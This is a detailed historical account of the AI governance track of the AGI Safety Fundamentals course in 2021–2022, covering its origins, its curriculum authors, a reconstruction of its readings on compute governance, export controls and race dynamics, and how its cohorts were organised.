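# The AI governance track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021–2022

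## What was the governance track, and how did it come about?

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was a free online course on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system whose cognitive skills carry over to many kinds of task, including tasks it was not trained for. EA Cambridge, a student and community group in Cambridge, England, started the course in 2021. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI safety among the most pressing problems. Each week, participants read assigned papers and blog posts, then discussed them with a facilitator in small groups called cohorts.

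The course began as an introduction to technical research on making AI systems safe. The governance track was its second branch, for people considering a career in AI policy or governance research. A shorter version of the track ran in the summer of 2021. The track received its own full eight-week curriculum on 29 November 2021, and the first participants to follow it started in January 2022. The track's start date therefore depends on which version is counted.

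### The first two rounds of AGISF

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, who went on to run the programme, talked with Richard Ngo about the state of AI safety in Cambridge. The only regular activity there was a reading group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning. Regulars had large and random gaps in their knowledge, keen newcomers came once and didn't return because they lacked context, and the most knowledgeable members learned little. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum for Cambridge and for anyone elsewhere who wanted it.

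*Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*, Cambridge Effective Altruism's call for facilitators of 6 December 2021, describes Ngo as a former DeepMind research engineer then working on OpenAI's policy team.

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The organisers wanted to test the readings and train people who could lead groups in later rounds.

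Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and applications for a second round opened in late May. Erwan expected about 50, but more than 250 arrived (the organisers gave the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another). Erwan attributed the surplus partly to lockdowns, which had left people around the world looking for things to do online. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators, though Ngo wrote of around 150 and 25 in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), and Cambridge Effective Altruism rounded up to 170 and 30.

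The summer round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for people with little background in it. Then, for seven weeks, cohorts of about five did roughly two hours of reading a week and met by video for an hour and a half. Participants could also spend about ten more hours over four weeks on an optional capstone project of their choice. Around 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which was good attendance for a free online course that offered no certificate.

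Participants who filled in the closing survey put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, up from 57.5% before the course. That gain deserves some caution because only 83 people answered, and they estimated the "before" figure from memory after the course. The organisers asked this way because applicants might overstate their commitment on an application form to get in. The averages also combine participants who joined for technical work with those who joined for governance.

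### What "AI governance" meant

Two definitions of AI governance circulated around the course. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance*, served for years as a map of the field. It described the central problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best secure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Sam Clarke's broader definition, which a later participant copied into course notes, *AGISF* (2023), covers "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions" that affect what AI does to society.

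Clarke's definition is wider than Dafoe's. It covers city ordinances as well as treaties, including arrangements that turn out badly, while Dafoe's includes the goal in the definition. Most writing from this community uses the term in a sense closer to Dafoe's. For example, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) lists norms, regulations, laws and international agreements that promote good outcomes from AI.

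People choosing between tracks needed to know how governance differed from alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Developing a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users is alignment work, while requiring a company to test the model for deception before release is governance. Governance also includes research into whether such a rule would work or whether a rival country would ignore it.

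The track dealt with transformative AI, a narrower subject than AI policy in general. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any AI with that effect, however it works, so a large collection of specialised systems could be transformative without any one of them being an AGI. This definition is convenient for governance because a government would have to cope with an upheaval of that size whatever kind of software caused it.

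### The three-week substitute of summer 2021

Some applicants to the summer round wanted to study governance, but the organisers had no material ready for them. For the governance cohorts, the organisers replaced the last three weeks of the technical curriculum with a short reading list they put together. These cohorts spent the first four weeks on the same material as everyone else.

So the first governance cohorts met in July and August 2021, half a year before the full curriculum came into use. The staffing suggests there were few of them. Three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. Five of the 28 led two cohorts each, but the organisers did not give their specialisms. If only the three specialists led governance groups, there were between three and six such groups, or 15 to 30 of the 168 participants at five people per group. The number could be higher if technical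 facilitators also led governance groups.

One participant in the summer round complained about the quality of the governance reading, writing in the feedback form that the "Governance of AI agenda" (evidently Dafoe's research agenda) did not seem to convey actual knowledge and was "more so repeating intuitions/open questions". The description is fair, and Dafoe might well have agreed with it, since a research agenda exists to set out open questions. Dafoe sorts them into three clusters: the technical landscape; the politics among firms, governments and other actors; and the ideal arrangements at which the world should aim. This is useful to a specialist looking for a thesis topic, but a newcomer with limited time may reasonably want to know what anyone has found out.

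The complaint may have nothing to do with the three-week substitute, because the technical participants were probably assigned the same document. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an adaptation of the AGISF syllabus from around this time, made the agenda's fourteen-page section on AI politics required reading in the final week, though the adapter may have changed the list. The complaint is also only one comment, which the organisers picked by hand to show the range of opinion, but it fits with other feedback from the round. A few participants found the readings in general too philosophical or abstract, and another was struck by how little work existed in some areas of governance and safety. Part of the problem was that the field had more questions than results in 2021.

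Participants in the same survey also asked for more content on strategy, such as when transformative AI might arrive and who would need to be in which positions when it did. One wrote that they had become less confident that aligning a single AI system with a single user would be enough, and more worried about incentives and society-wide problems.

### From three weeks to eight

The organisers did not at first plan a separate course for the following round. Ngo published the revised technical curriculum on 20 October 2021 and invited applications for January. In the application form at that point, the organisers said only that they hoped to have a governance track, in which participants would "spend some weeks focusing on governance". They expected it to suit people from a broader range of academic backgrounds. A reader who asked for the reading list was told that it was not final, and that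 a rough version would replace weeks 5 to 7.

That plan would have added less to Ngo's October outline than it seems to. Week 5 covered breaking hard tasks into parts that humans can check, and week 6 covered interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks) and mathematical theories of agents. But week 7 already covered AI governance for all participants. Its four core readings took about two hours, nearly half of which went to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A governance participant under the October plan would therefore have spent three weeks on governance, compared with one for a technical participant, and would still have spent more than half the course on the case for worrying about AGI and on methods for training AI from human data.

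About six weeks later the plan had changed, and on 29 November Ngo added a line to the October post to say that the governance track now had a curriculum. Its designers called it "AI Governance Fundamentals" and announced it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post now titled *AI Governance Course*. It had eight weeks of readings, with group discussions and speaker sessions, followed by a capstone project. Applications closed on 15 December, so people who wanted to see the readings before applying had a little over two weeks. Anyone who applied in October or early November did so before the track had taken this form.

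A reader of *AI Governance Course* asked whether there would be another round the next year, and was told that the course would probably run at least once a year, but that it was too early to promise this before seeing how the first run went. The reader was also told that someone considering a career change might do better to start on the most interesting parts of the public curriculum right away than to wait another six months for a place.

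### The reason for a separate course

According to the opening of the announcement, many people were interested in the governance of transformative AI, but the field had "no scalable introduction" that combined breadth and depth with context, accountability and information about careers. Newcomers who knew the right people could already get a good introduction by talking to them, but researchers have time for only so many of these conversations. A public curriculum with volunteer or modestly paid facilitators can teach a hundred people at a time, and the summer round had just shown that this format worked for alignment.

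The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local effective altruism groups, later recommended the curriculum to them in similar terms, describing it as an efficient way to learn the foundations for research or policy work on transformative AI.

The announcement gave only anecdotal evidence for this diagnosis, and described it as such. The small size of the field lends the diagnosis some support. A participant's notes in *AGISF* record that about 60 people were working on AI governance in 2022. That figure is second-hand, and it must exclude the far larger number of officials and company staff who dealt with everyday AI policy. A field that small does not usually have a textbook, but it did have reading lists, and at least one of them is connected to the person who did much of the work on the new curriculum.

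### Who wrote the curriculum

That person was Mauricio, who posted on the EA Forum as "Mau". In late 2021, the AGISF organisers wrote that they were developing the curriculum with AI governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). They thanked Mauricio in particular, using only his first name, for "working so hard on this".

SERI is a collaboration of Stanford faculty and students who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. It launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum's entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, and its activities included a summer research programme for undergraduates and a class on preventing human extinction. In December 2021, Cambridge Effective Altruism credited SERI organisers with designing the governance curriculum "in collaboration with Richard" (Ngo). The two accounts are consistent if Mauricio was one of those organisers,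 which is the natural reading, though it is not explicit in either account. Ngo's contribution is harder to judge, because "in collaboration" could mean anything from joint drafting to a round of comments.

Mauricio's surname may be Baker, but this is only an inference from a matching first name, university and field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile, *Mauricio Baker*, describes a doctoral researcher who studies how countries could oversee specialised AI hardware and holds a bachelor's and a master's degree from Stanford.

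The AI governance researchers who helped in 2021 remain unnamed. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023) credits better-known people, including Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine, with input to the later version of the course, but no evidence links those three to the November 2021 curriculum. BlueDot Impact is the non-profit that members of the organising team founded and that took over the courses.

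Mauricio's name also appears in an older AI governance reading list, an untitled and unfinished document that someone compiled from several earlier ones. The compiler drew on recommendations from two people identified as Ashwin and Felipe, an Oxford reading group's list, and one week of a syllabus on the social sciences and existential risk. A page of links at the end lists that syllabus under "Mauricio / Felipe". The compiler covered an introduction to the field, forecasting, AI in China, the dispute between near-term and long-term concerns, and American public opinion, then noted that the rest was "in flux". One entry treats the European Union's proposed AI regulation of April 2021 as recent news, so at least part of the list dates from that spring or later, shortly before AGISF's summer round.

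The list casts some doubt on the claim that newcomers had nowhere to start. By mid-2021 there were at least four collections of governance readings, which someone used to compile a fifth. The collections overlapped, their authors were identified only by first name, and the fifth was unfinished. A newcomer who found one had no way to tell whether it was good and nobody to discuss it with. The announcement of *AI Governance Fundamentals* had made a similar complaint.

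Someone with access to the document later added a warning at the top that the list was "pretty old" and not very good, and that a "newer syllabus" would probably be a better use of the reader's time. The newer syllabus is probably the AGISF curriculum, since it covers the same subject, it appeared within months, and someone named Mauricio contributed to each. But the warning does not name the syllabus, and other groups were also compiling lists in those years.

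## What did participants read and discuss?

No full copy of the January 2022 reading list has been found, so the account below is a reconstruction. The post *AI Governance Course* originally included a shortened outline, but the organisers later deleted it because updates had made most of it obsolete, and linked to the current version instead. A reader who returned to the post for the "non-abbreviated" curriculum found a likely candidate by chance, through a link in a footnote.

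### What is left of the list

The only reading whose week is known is a 2021 document, included in Week 7, that described organisations relevant to long-term AI governance. It was useful to participants wondering where to apply for work.

The general content of the other weeks is clearer. *What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, an undated page of questions and answers, describes a curriculum of research up to 2022 with four subjects: why governance might be worth working on now, the large-scale risks, the actors who will steer AI's development, and the strategic considerations and policy tools that bear on their choices. The course may well have taught them in this order, though the description could equally fit a version from later in 2022.

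The best evidence for individual readings is a copy of the list from a year and a half later, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. Its eight weeks covered machine learning, catastrophic risks, the difficulty of making AI safe, standards and regulation, non-proliferation, international agreements, other proposals, and careers. The order in 2022 may have been different. Of the 40 core readings, 19 date from 2023, including all four in the week on standards and regulation. Another 12 date from 2022, so they must have been added after the organisers released the curriculum in November 2021. Three of those 12 (two essays by Holden Karnofsky and one by Katja Grace) came out in December 2022, too late for anyone who took the course that year.

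That leaves nine readings old enough for the first list. The table sorts them by subject, with the 2022 additions beside them.

| Subject | Old enough for the first list | Dated 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Ben Buchanan on the "AI triad" (2020); Richard Ngo's short introduction (2021); two 3Blue1Brown videos on neural networks (2017) | None |
| Risks and AI safety | Victoria Krakovna and others on systems that exploit loopholes in their goals (2020) | Daniel Eth on the need for alignment work; Vael Gates on researchers' opinions; Karnofsky on measuring safety; a course page on global vulnerability |
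| Non-proliferation | Remco Zwetsloot on competition for technical talent (2021) | Karnofsky on the problem of when to deploy AI |
| International agreements | Ben Garfinkel on new cryptographic technologies (2021) | A course page on models of government and cooperation |
| Other proposals | OpenAI's Charter (2018) and its announcement of a capped-profit company (2019); Allan Dafoe's research agenda (2018) | Grace on slowing AI down |
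| Careers | None | Course pages on strategy research, US policy and European policy; 80,000 Hours on China; a piece on technical work in governance |

The nine are only candidates, since the organisers could have added an old paper in 2023. The first list must also have included readings that later editions dropped. For example, it evidently had something on policy tools, but everything in the 2023 week on regulation is too recent to have been on it.

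### Dafoe's case for building a field

Participants probably read Dafoe's essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), though it has not been confirmed as part of the January 2022 list. It came first in the older, unfinished reading list that drew on Mauricio's material. A participant's notes in *AGISF* cover it under week 7, which matches the technical track's single week on governance. The 2023 governance list has Dafoe's research agenda instead of the essay.

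Dafoe starts with the forms that advanced AI could take. Much of the earlier writing had imagined a single superintelligent system, which makes the main questions who builds it and whether it does what they want. Dafoe adds two other possibilities. In one, many AI systems interact with each other and with people, somewhat like species in an ecosystem. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and changes the economy and the balance of military power as it spreads. In both cases, a disaster could happen without a malfunction or anyone intending it. Automated surveillance could help a dictator stay in power, new sensors could make nuclear deterrence less stable, and competition could push everyone to give up things they value to keep up.

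Dafoe then asks how research can help when nobody knows which of these problems will arrive first. He thinks much of the benefit comes from the expertise, contacts and reputation that people gain by studying a question, which they can use later on a problem that nobody foresaw. This benefit is left out when research is treated as a product, where a scholar answers an important question in a paper and a decision-maker uses the answer. For example, a specialist in chip supply chains might be the right person to advise a minister who has a week to decide on an export rule, even if the minister has read nothing the specialist published.

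This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but it is very hard to refute. Supporters of almost any unproductive research programme could say that it was building a field. The argument is more persuasive if somebody can say which skills are scarce and which decisions they would affect. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, which Sam Clarke published on 18 January 2022 as the first full round was starting, partly does this. Clarke describes the kinds of work in the field, sketches how each might do some good, and lists who was doing it. One example of research with a definite target is estimating how much computation the human brain performs to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

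The field's later growth supports part of Dafoe's theory. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* gives an expert's 2022 estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people did technical work on governance with a focus on large-scale risks. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda for the area, had more than 15 co-authors. Co-authors aren't full-time staff, so the comparison is loose. The agenda also doesn't show whether the new experts changed any decisions, which was the point of Dafoe's theory.

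### Who could pull which lever

A policy lever is a way for an actor to influence AI development. Different people, with different constraints, control laws, visa rules and company promises, though newcomers tend to ask what "we" should do about AI. The table lists the main levers in the surviving material.

| Actor | Lever | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Laws regulating AI | In practice, 60 of 100 senators, because of the filibuster |
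| US president and Senate | A formal treaty | 67 senators |
| Government departments | Export controls, visas, worker training | Existing law and the priorities of the current administration |
| Standards bodies | Technical standards that regulations can cite | A shortage of people who can turn safety methods into exact tests |
| AI companies | Testing before release, limits on publication, promises to share gains | Rivals who don't do the same |
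| Chip makers and data centres | Devices that measure or limit computing | Most of the devices do not exist yet |

The Senate figures come from BlueDot Impact's *Overviews of Some Basic Models of Governments and International Cooperation*. It concludes from them that a bill's sponsors may do best to regulate a few very risky activities and leave the many low-risk ones alone, because a bill that needs votes from both parties also has to get past well-funded companies and agencies. A standards process could also give companies a lawful way to set common limits, whereas agreeing among themselves to compete less fiercely may break antitrust law.

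OpenAI's two documents are examples of a company voluntarily limiting itself. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. In the 2019 announcement, it capped the returns that investors could earn. If the first company to build AGI can't keep all the profits, its competitors have less reason to neglect safety. But a company can usually undo its own promise, and OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

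A different problem is that governments sometimes turn to technical tools that engineers can't yet supply. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) gives the example of watermarking, which hides a mark in AI output so that others can identify it. Policymakers promoted watermarking while it was still uncertain that it would work. Bucknall also cites an index of company transparency, in which developers reported well on what their models could do but poorly on the models' effects.

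### The AI triad

Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarises modern AI in one sentence: machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. In Project Maven, the US military's programme for analysing drone footage, the data are photos and videos that people have labelled with the right answers. The algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the system until its answers match the labels, and the computing power (or "compute") comes from the chips that carry out the adjustments.

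The three parts call for different policies, so a government has to decide which one matters most. A 2023 participant's notes, *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, use algorithms as an example. Better algorithms come from skilled people, and a country with too few of these people can change its visa rules, retrain workers, certify AI skills or pay for more teachers. Those measures do little for a country whose researchers lack chips.

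Chips deserved attention because the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000 since 2012, according to an OpenAI analysis that Buchanan cites. That is about 18 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

Chips are also much easier to control than algorithms or data, which can be copied at almost no cost. Researchers who change jobs take their ideas with them. BlueDot Impact's *Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem* shows how fast such knowledge spreads. Huawei released a language model of comparable size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and about six developers had done the same within roughly another half-year. Chips are physical objects, so two laboratories can't both use all of the same chip at once, and inspectors can count them. Thousands of chips together draw a great deal of power and give off heat. Very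 few companies can make the most advanced ones.

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* suggests several ways to use these properties. Devices on a data centre's network switches could detect unusually large training runs, and counters on the chips could record how much computing they had done. A chip could also stop working unless it received regular authorisation. A regulator could then apply rules only to the biggest projects, which is easier to get through a legislature than a rule for everyone who uses a computer. All of this was speculative in 2022. The devices would have to be cheap, secure and private, and since nothing is tamper-proof, the realistic aim is to make large-scale tampering too expensive.

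A limit set in units of compute also becomes less effective over time. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had been halving every 16 months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth of the original compute after four years, and a threshold that once covered every dangerous system would miss many. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to monitor many more companies.

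The idea was still being taught in 2026. The objectives in *Week 7* of an MIT course that year include explaining how control of compute can let governments monitor AI development, influence who gets resources, and enforce rules, as well as the limits of each.

### A worked example: the chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The course's first full round had ended months earlier, and someone who had taken it could have used what they learned to analyse the rule.

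They would have started with the triad. The rule mainly targeted compute, since it did nothing about published algorithms or data already in China. A government department acted under existing export law, so the rule did not need 60 votes in the Senate. In the course's terms, the rule was an example of non-proliferation, which includes restricting inputs other than knowledge.

The rule covered equipment as well as chips because a ban on chips alone would stop a Chinese company from buying them immediately but give it a strong reason to buy from a domestic factory later. Restricting the machines that such a factory needs delays that shift. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make some of the most important machines, so the policy depended on allies, and both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. The course material on government had described America's alliances with most wealthy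 democracies as a source of this kind of influence.

Buyers and sellers could get around the 2022 rule in several ways. It applied only to chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing and a threshold for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections, which was legal because it fell below the second threshold. The Commerce Department rewrote the test a year later. Buyers could also smuggle chips or rent them in other countries, which the tracking devices described in the technical piece would help to detect.

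A careful reader would also have seen that the controls could make a later agreement with China harder. If Chinese leaders took them as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind, they would have less reason to trust an American proposal for mutual restraint. The controls might also buy time for safety work, but the triad gives a government no way to weigh that benefit against the harm to a later agreement. Whether the controls worked is also unsettled, and MIT's 2026 course includes this as a question for students to assess.

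### Why states might race, and what they would have to check

In its account of global vulnerability, BlueDot Impact describes four incentives that push actors towards unsafe deployment. Some will misjudge the risk. Some will expect the first developer to take everything. Whoever deploys first gets the benefits, while the rest of the world shares the danger. A developer that fully understands the risks may still deploy first if it expects a rival to be reckless, because its own system seems safer.

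Suppose, as an invented example of the third incentive, that a country gains 10 units by deploying early but adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which the world would lose 5,000. The expected loss is 50, five times the gain. If the country bears only a tenth of that, its own expected loss is 5, so going ahead looks worthwhile to it.

The course used two standard models from game theory to show that what would stop a race depends on the preferences of those in it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Trust doesn't help, because even a country certain of its rival's restraint would rush. The payoffs have to change, for instance through penalties. In an assurance game, each side prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too, and rushes only for fear that the other will. Good evidence that the other side is being cautious is then enough to stop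 the race. Real governments may not know which game they are in, and hawks and doves in the same cabinet could disagree about it.

Either way, an agreement needs verification. Inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are, how much computing the largest training runs use, whether there are secret data centres, and whether finished models pass the agreed tests. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* compares this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a wide range of equipment. Satellite images and heat signatures might reveal a hidden site. The hard part is checking a training run without learning a company's or an army's secrets. Garfinkel's report on cryptography is relevant to a governance course because some of the methods it surveys let one party prove a statement about its data without showing the data.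 In his 2025 talk, Bucknall still listed verification among the capacities that technical governance has to develop.

A footnote on the vulnerability page suggests that restraining competition might be nearly sufficient for safe AI, since developers who want to survive would then invest enough in safety. This claim deserves more doubt than it gets there, because misjudgment is the first incentive on the page's own list, and a developer with no rivals can still be wrong about whether its system is safe. The main text does acknowledge a different danger, that too much central control could lock in bad values or help an authoritarian government.

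### The pages written for the course

The course team wrote several of the readings itself, mostly where it thought existing writing was scattered or missing. The pages on vulnerability, models of government and careers are credited only to the "AI Safety Fundamentals Team". The vulnerability page, at least in its current form, was written after the first round, because it mentions a Google image model that followed OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in the spring of 2022. The page on models of government is mostly links to short videos, and readers could skip any topic they already knew.

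*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* has the same byline, but it is written in the first person singular and a footnote mentions "this forum", so it evidently began as a forum post by one person. The acknowledgements include Lennart Heim and Gabriel Mukobi, who both later co-authored the agenda by Reuel and colleagues. Another co-author of that agenda was a Mauricio Baker, who may be the Mauricio who worked on the curriculum.

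The career pages carried the plainest warnings about their own limits. According to BlueDot Impact's page on AI strategy research, its advice rests mostly on one person's interpretation of informal conversations and scattered online sources, and is "likely flawed and incomplete". In September 2025, BlueDot Impact added a note to the top of its page on US policy recommending the site Emerging Tech Policy Careers as a better alternative.

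## How were the 2022 cohorts run, and how did the track differ from the technical one?

The governance track shared its schedule, application deadline and organisers with the technical track, so most of the evidence about how it ran comes from descriptions of the whole programme. People anywhere in the world could apply as participants or facilitators until 15 December 2021. Cohorts met online by default, though the organisers hoped to form some in-person groups where enough participants lived near each other.

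### From application to first meeting

The organisers had rewritten the application form to ask more explicitly about experience. In the summer they had asked open questions, such as what applicants would like to learn about AI safety. Some people wrote at length and others wrote one sentence, and the organisers thought they had probably turned away good candidates for being terse.

An eleven-week course ending in March had to begin by mid-January. That left about a month, including Christmas, to choose participants, find facilitators and form groups. In a later review of the 2022 technical course, BlueDot Impact said that assessing applications took two people two weeks, and that logistics then took one person three months full-time.

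On the technical track, the organisers put participants in groups of four to six, matched by prior knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. In the summer they had also considered career level. Facilitators thought the matching was important, and participants who found it hard to join in sometimes said their peers knew more than they did. No description of the criteria for governance cohorts survives. Skill in machine learning would have been a poor guide to whether, for example, a law student and a civil servant could usefully discuss export controls.

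Jamie B (2022), one of the organisers, described in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* how cohorts were being formed that August. A script used numerical scores to sort people into clusters with similar backgrounds, and a web page collected the times when they were free. Another program then split each cluster of about 50 into cohorts of about six participants and one facilitator. The parts didn't fit together well, and forming the groups still took 80 hours of staff time a week for two or three weeks, or roughly 20 to 30 minutes for each of the 520 participants mentioned in the post.

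Organisers also had to move participants to another cohort by hand when they couldn't make their usual time. According to Jamie B, this took 5 to 10 hours a week for 500 people. BlueDot Impact later wrote that each move took 5 to 10 minutes at the start of 2023. If both figures are right, about 60 of the 500 changed cohort each week.

### The weekly sessions

The weekly discussion still lasted an hour and a half by default. Some people in the summer round had tired after an hour, while others wanted to talk for much longer, so the organisers planned to let facilitators vary the length and to encourage a break halfway through. They also wanted facilitators to speak to each participant individually early in the course, and to consider asking one person to summarise each week's readings.

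Facilitators received a weekly guide with discussion prompts. BlueDot Impact later criticized the 2022 discussion plans as "just a few open-ended prompts". The governance track's own prompts are lost, but the ones Ngo wrote for the technical track's governance material later in 2022 give an idea of the style. In one, he asks how worried participants are about misuse of AI compared with accidents and structural risks (the kind of harm Dafoe described, which needs neither a malfunction nor bad intent). In another, he asks whether a government or a company will develop AGI, and how the answer would affect governance. Questions like these get people talking, but whether they learn much depends on how well the facilitator knows the subject.

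The number of people who attended is unknown. The organisers had counted attendance in the summer, and for 2022 they planned automatic emails to people who missed a session, with links to other cohorts later in the week. But attendance records relied on facilitators filling in a form after each session, and BlueDot Impact says they ignored it most of the time. The organisers didn't know who was doing the readings either. BlueDot Impact wrote this about the technical course, but the same team ran the governance track with the same tools, so the governance track's records were probably no better.

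### Speakers

The announcement promised speaker sessions without naming any speakers. The summer round had five sessions, with an average audience of about 30, and the organisers recorded them for people in other time zones.

In February 2022, in the middle of the round, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a talk to EA Cambridge on how AI governance could go wrong. It was more likely a public talk for the local group than a course session, although course participants in Cambridge could have attended. Belfield called it "an effective altruism talk", spoke in a lecture room, and began by explaining effective altruism and defining AI governance. The published transcript has no reference to the course.

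### The capstone project and the eleven weeks

The capstone project followed the readings. On the technical track, Ngo kept it at ten hours or more over four weeks, followed by an informal presentation to the cohort. Participants could learn a technical skill, summarise or criticise existing work, or try something new. A literature review or a critique of a reading would have suited governance participants equally well, but no list of governance projects from 2022 has been found.

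Projects had been one of the weaker parts of the summer round. Participants rated them 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the discussions, though most of the low scores came from people who hadn't finished one. The organisers didn't explain the projects properly until around week 6. Michael Aird's talk on how research leads to change in the world would have helped people choose a topic, but it came near the end of the project period. For 2022 the organisers promised earlier information, more check-ins and the option to work in teams. BlueDot Impact described the projects on the technical course of February 2023 as "totally unstructured and not helpful", so the organisers may not have managed much of this.

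*AI Governance Course* gives the whole programme's length as 11 weeks, but eight weeks of readings and four of project work make 12. The organisers never explained the difference. The last week of reading may have overlapped with the first week of the project, or the organisers may have counted from the first meeting to the final presentation, which would be 11 weeks if the presentation came four weeks after the eighth weekly meeting.

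The announced workload was about two to four hours a week. Two hours is plausible for the project weeks, since ten hours over four weeks is two and a half hours a week. In a reading week, two hours would leave only half an hour for the readings after a full-length discussion. Even four hours may have been too low for a conscientious participant, since people in the summer round, which had a similar format, reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week.

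### Finding and paying facilitators

The organisers expected that a shortage of facilitators with the right expertise would limit the size of the round. They asked for people who already knew at least half of the readings in one of the two curricula and could summarise the ideas. Facilitators didn't need experience of leading discussions, because the organisers could train them.

The organisers offered facilitators £800 for the eight weeks, to keep or donate. On 10 December Ngo added a line to the October post giving the same pay as $1,000, which the organisers treated as roughly equal to £800 in their call for facilitators. The organisers estimated the work at about four hours a week, or £25 an hour, while Ngo estimated two to three hours. Four was more realistic, because summer facilitators had spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the sessions.

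Money didn't solve the shortage of facilitators. BlueDot Impact recalls messaging people in its network at the last minute in 2022 to ask whether they would facilitate or could recommend someone, and calls the shortage "a significant barrier to growth". At six participants per cohort, 520 people need 87 cohorts, and the summer round had run with 28 facilitators. The governance track was probably harder to staff than the technical one, since so few of those 28 had specialised in governance.

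### How many people took the governance track

The organisers published no figures for governance applicants, participants, facilitators or cohorts in 2022. The totals they did publish cover other groups and conflict with each other.

Jamie B wrote that the programme had grown from 15 participants to 230 and then to 520, but did not give separate figures for each track. BlueDot Impact counted 450 applications and 342 offers for the technical track alone. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in a "first AI safety course" in 2022 and dates the expansion into governance to 2023, so it omits the 2022 governance track.

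Subtracting the 342 technical offers from 520 leaves 178 people for governance, while subtracting them from 400 leaves 58. Jamie B's figure of about 650 applications to "round 2" favours the higher result if it refers to the 2022 round, because the 450 technical applications would leave about 200 for governance. It can't refer to summer 2021, when around 260 people applied. However, Jamie B's participant counts seem to run high. The summer round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, a total of 196, well short of 230. The 400 might also be a loose figure for the technical track alone, in which case subtracting the technical offers from it wouldn't give a governance figure.

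A rough guess is therefore 60 to 180 governance participants in about 10 to 36 cohorts, though the true numbers could be lower or higher. Even 60 participants would be at least double the likely number in the summer's governance groups.

### The two tracks side by side

| | Governance track | Technical track |
|---|---|---|
| Intended participants | People considering a career in policy or governance research | People with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning who are considering alignment research |
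| Prior knowledge | No stated requirement; the organisers expected it to suit more academic backgrounds | No machine learning, but some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation |
| Curriculum author | Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with Ngo | Ngo |
| Introductory machine-learning week | Unconfirmed for 2022 | Optional, with a lecture and group exercises instead of a discussion |
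| Balance of topics | Reasons to work on governance, large-scale risks, the main actors, policy tools | Half on the case for worrying about AGI, half on technical proposals, with one week on governance |
| Workload | About 2–4 hours a week | About 2 hours of preparation and a 1.5-hour discussion each week |

The stated requirement for the technical track comes from Ngo's later 2022 version, and the organisers may have been less explicit in January.

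The machine-learning week is the least certain entry. BlueDot Impact's 2023 governance course opened with such a week, which used a short introduction by Ngo and two videos on neural networks. All three were also core readings in the technical track's optional week in October 2021. The governance track clearly borrowed them at some point, and borrowing them from the start would have been the easiest way to teach beginners, but that doesn't prove it did.

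### How much governance did technical participants see?

In October 2021, the technical track's week on governance had 125 minutes of core reading, slightly more than any other week for which Ngo listed complete times.

The week began with Dafoe's 25-minute argument for building a field. In his research agenda on cooperation and conflict (2019), which also took 25 minutes, Jesse Clifton treated governance as a way to prevent failures of cooperation. A central question in the agenda is whether actors can make credible commitments. Without them, two governments may end up fighting even if both prefer a deal. In his 15-minute review of grants for AI governance (2020), Luke Muehlhauser identified some useful work in a young field.

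The remaining hour went to Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is in it. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might make it easy to destroy civilisation, and nobody can put a ball back. Ngo told participants to stop at the section on preventive policing, where Bostrom begins to discuss intrusive surveillance as a possible defence. This kept the reading to an hour but left out the paper's most contentious governance proposal. A discussion of what a government may do to its citizens to prevent a catastrophe would have suited a governance week well.

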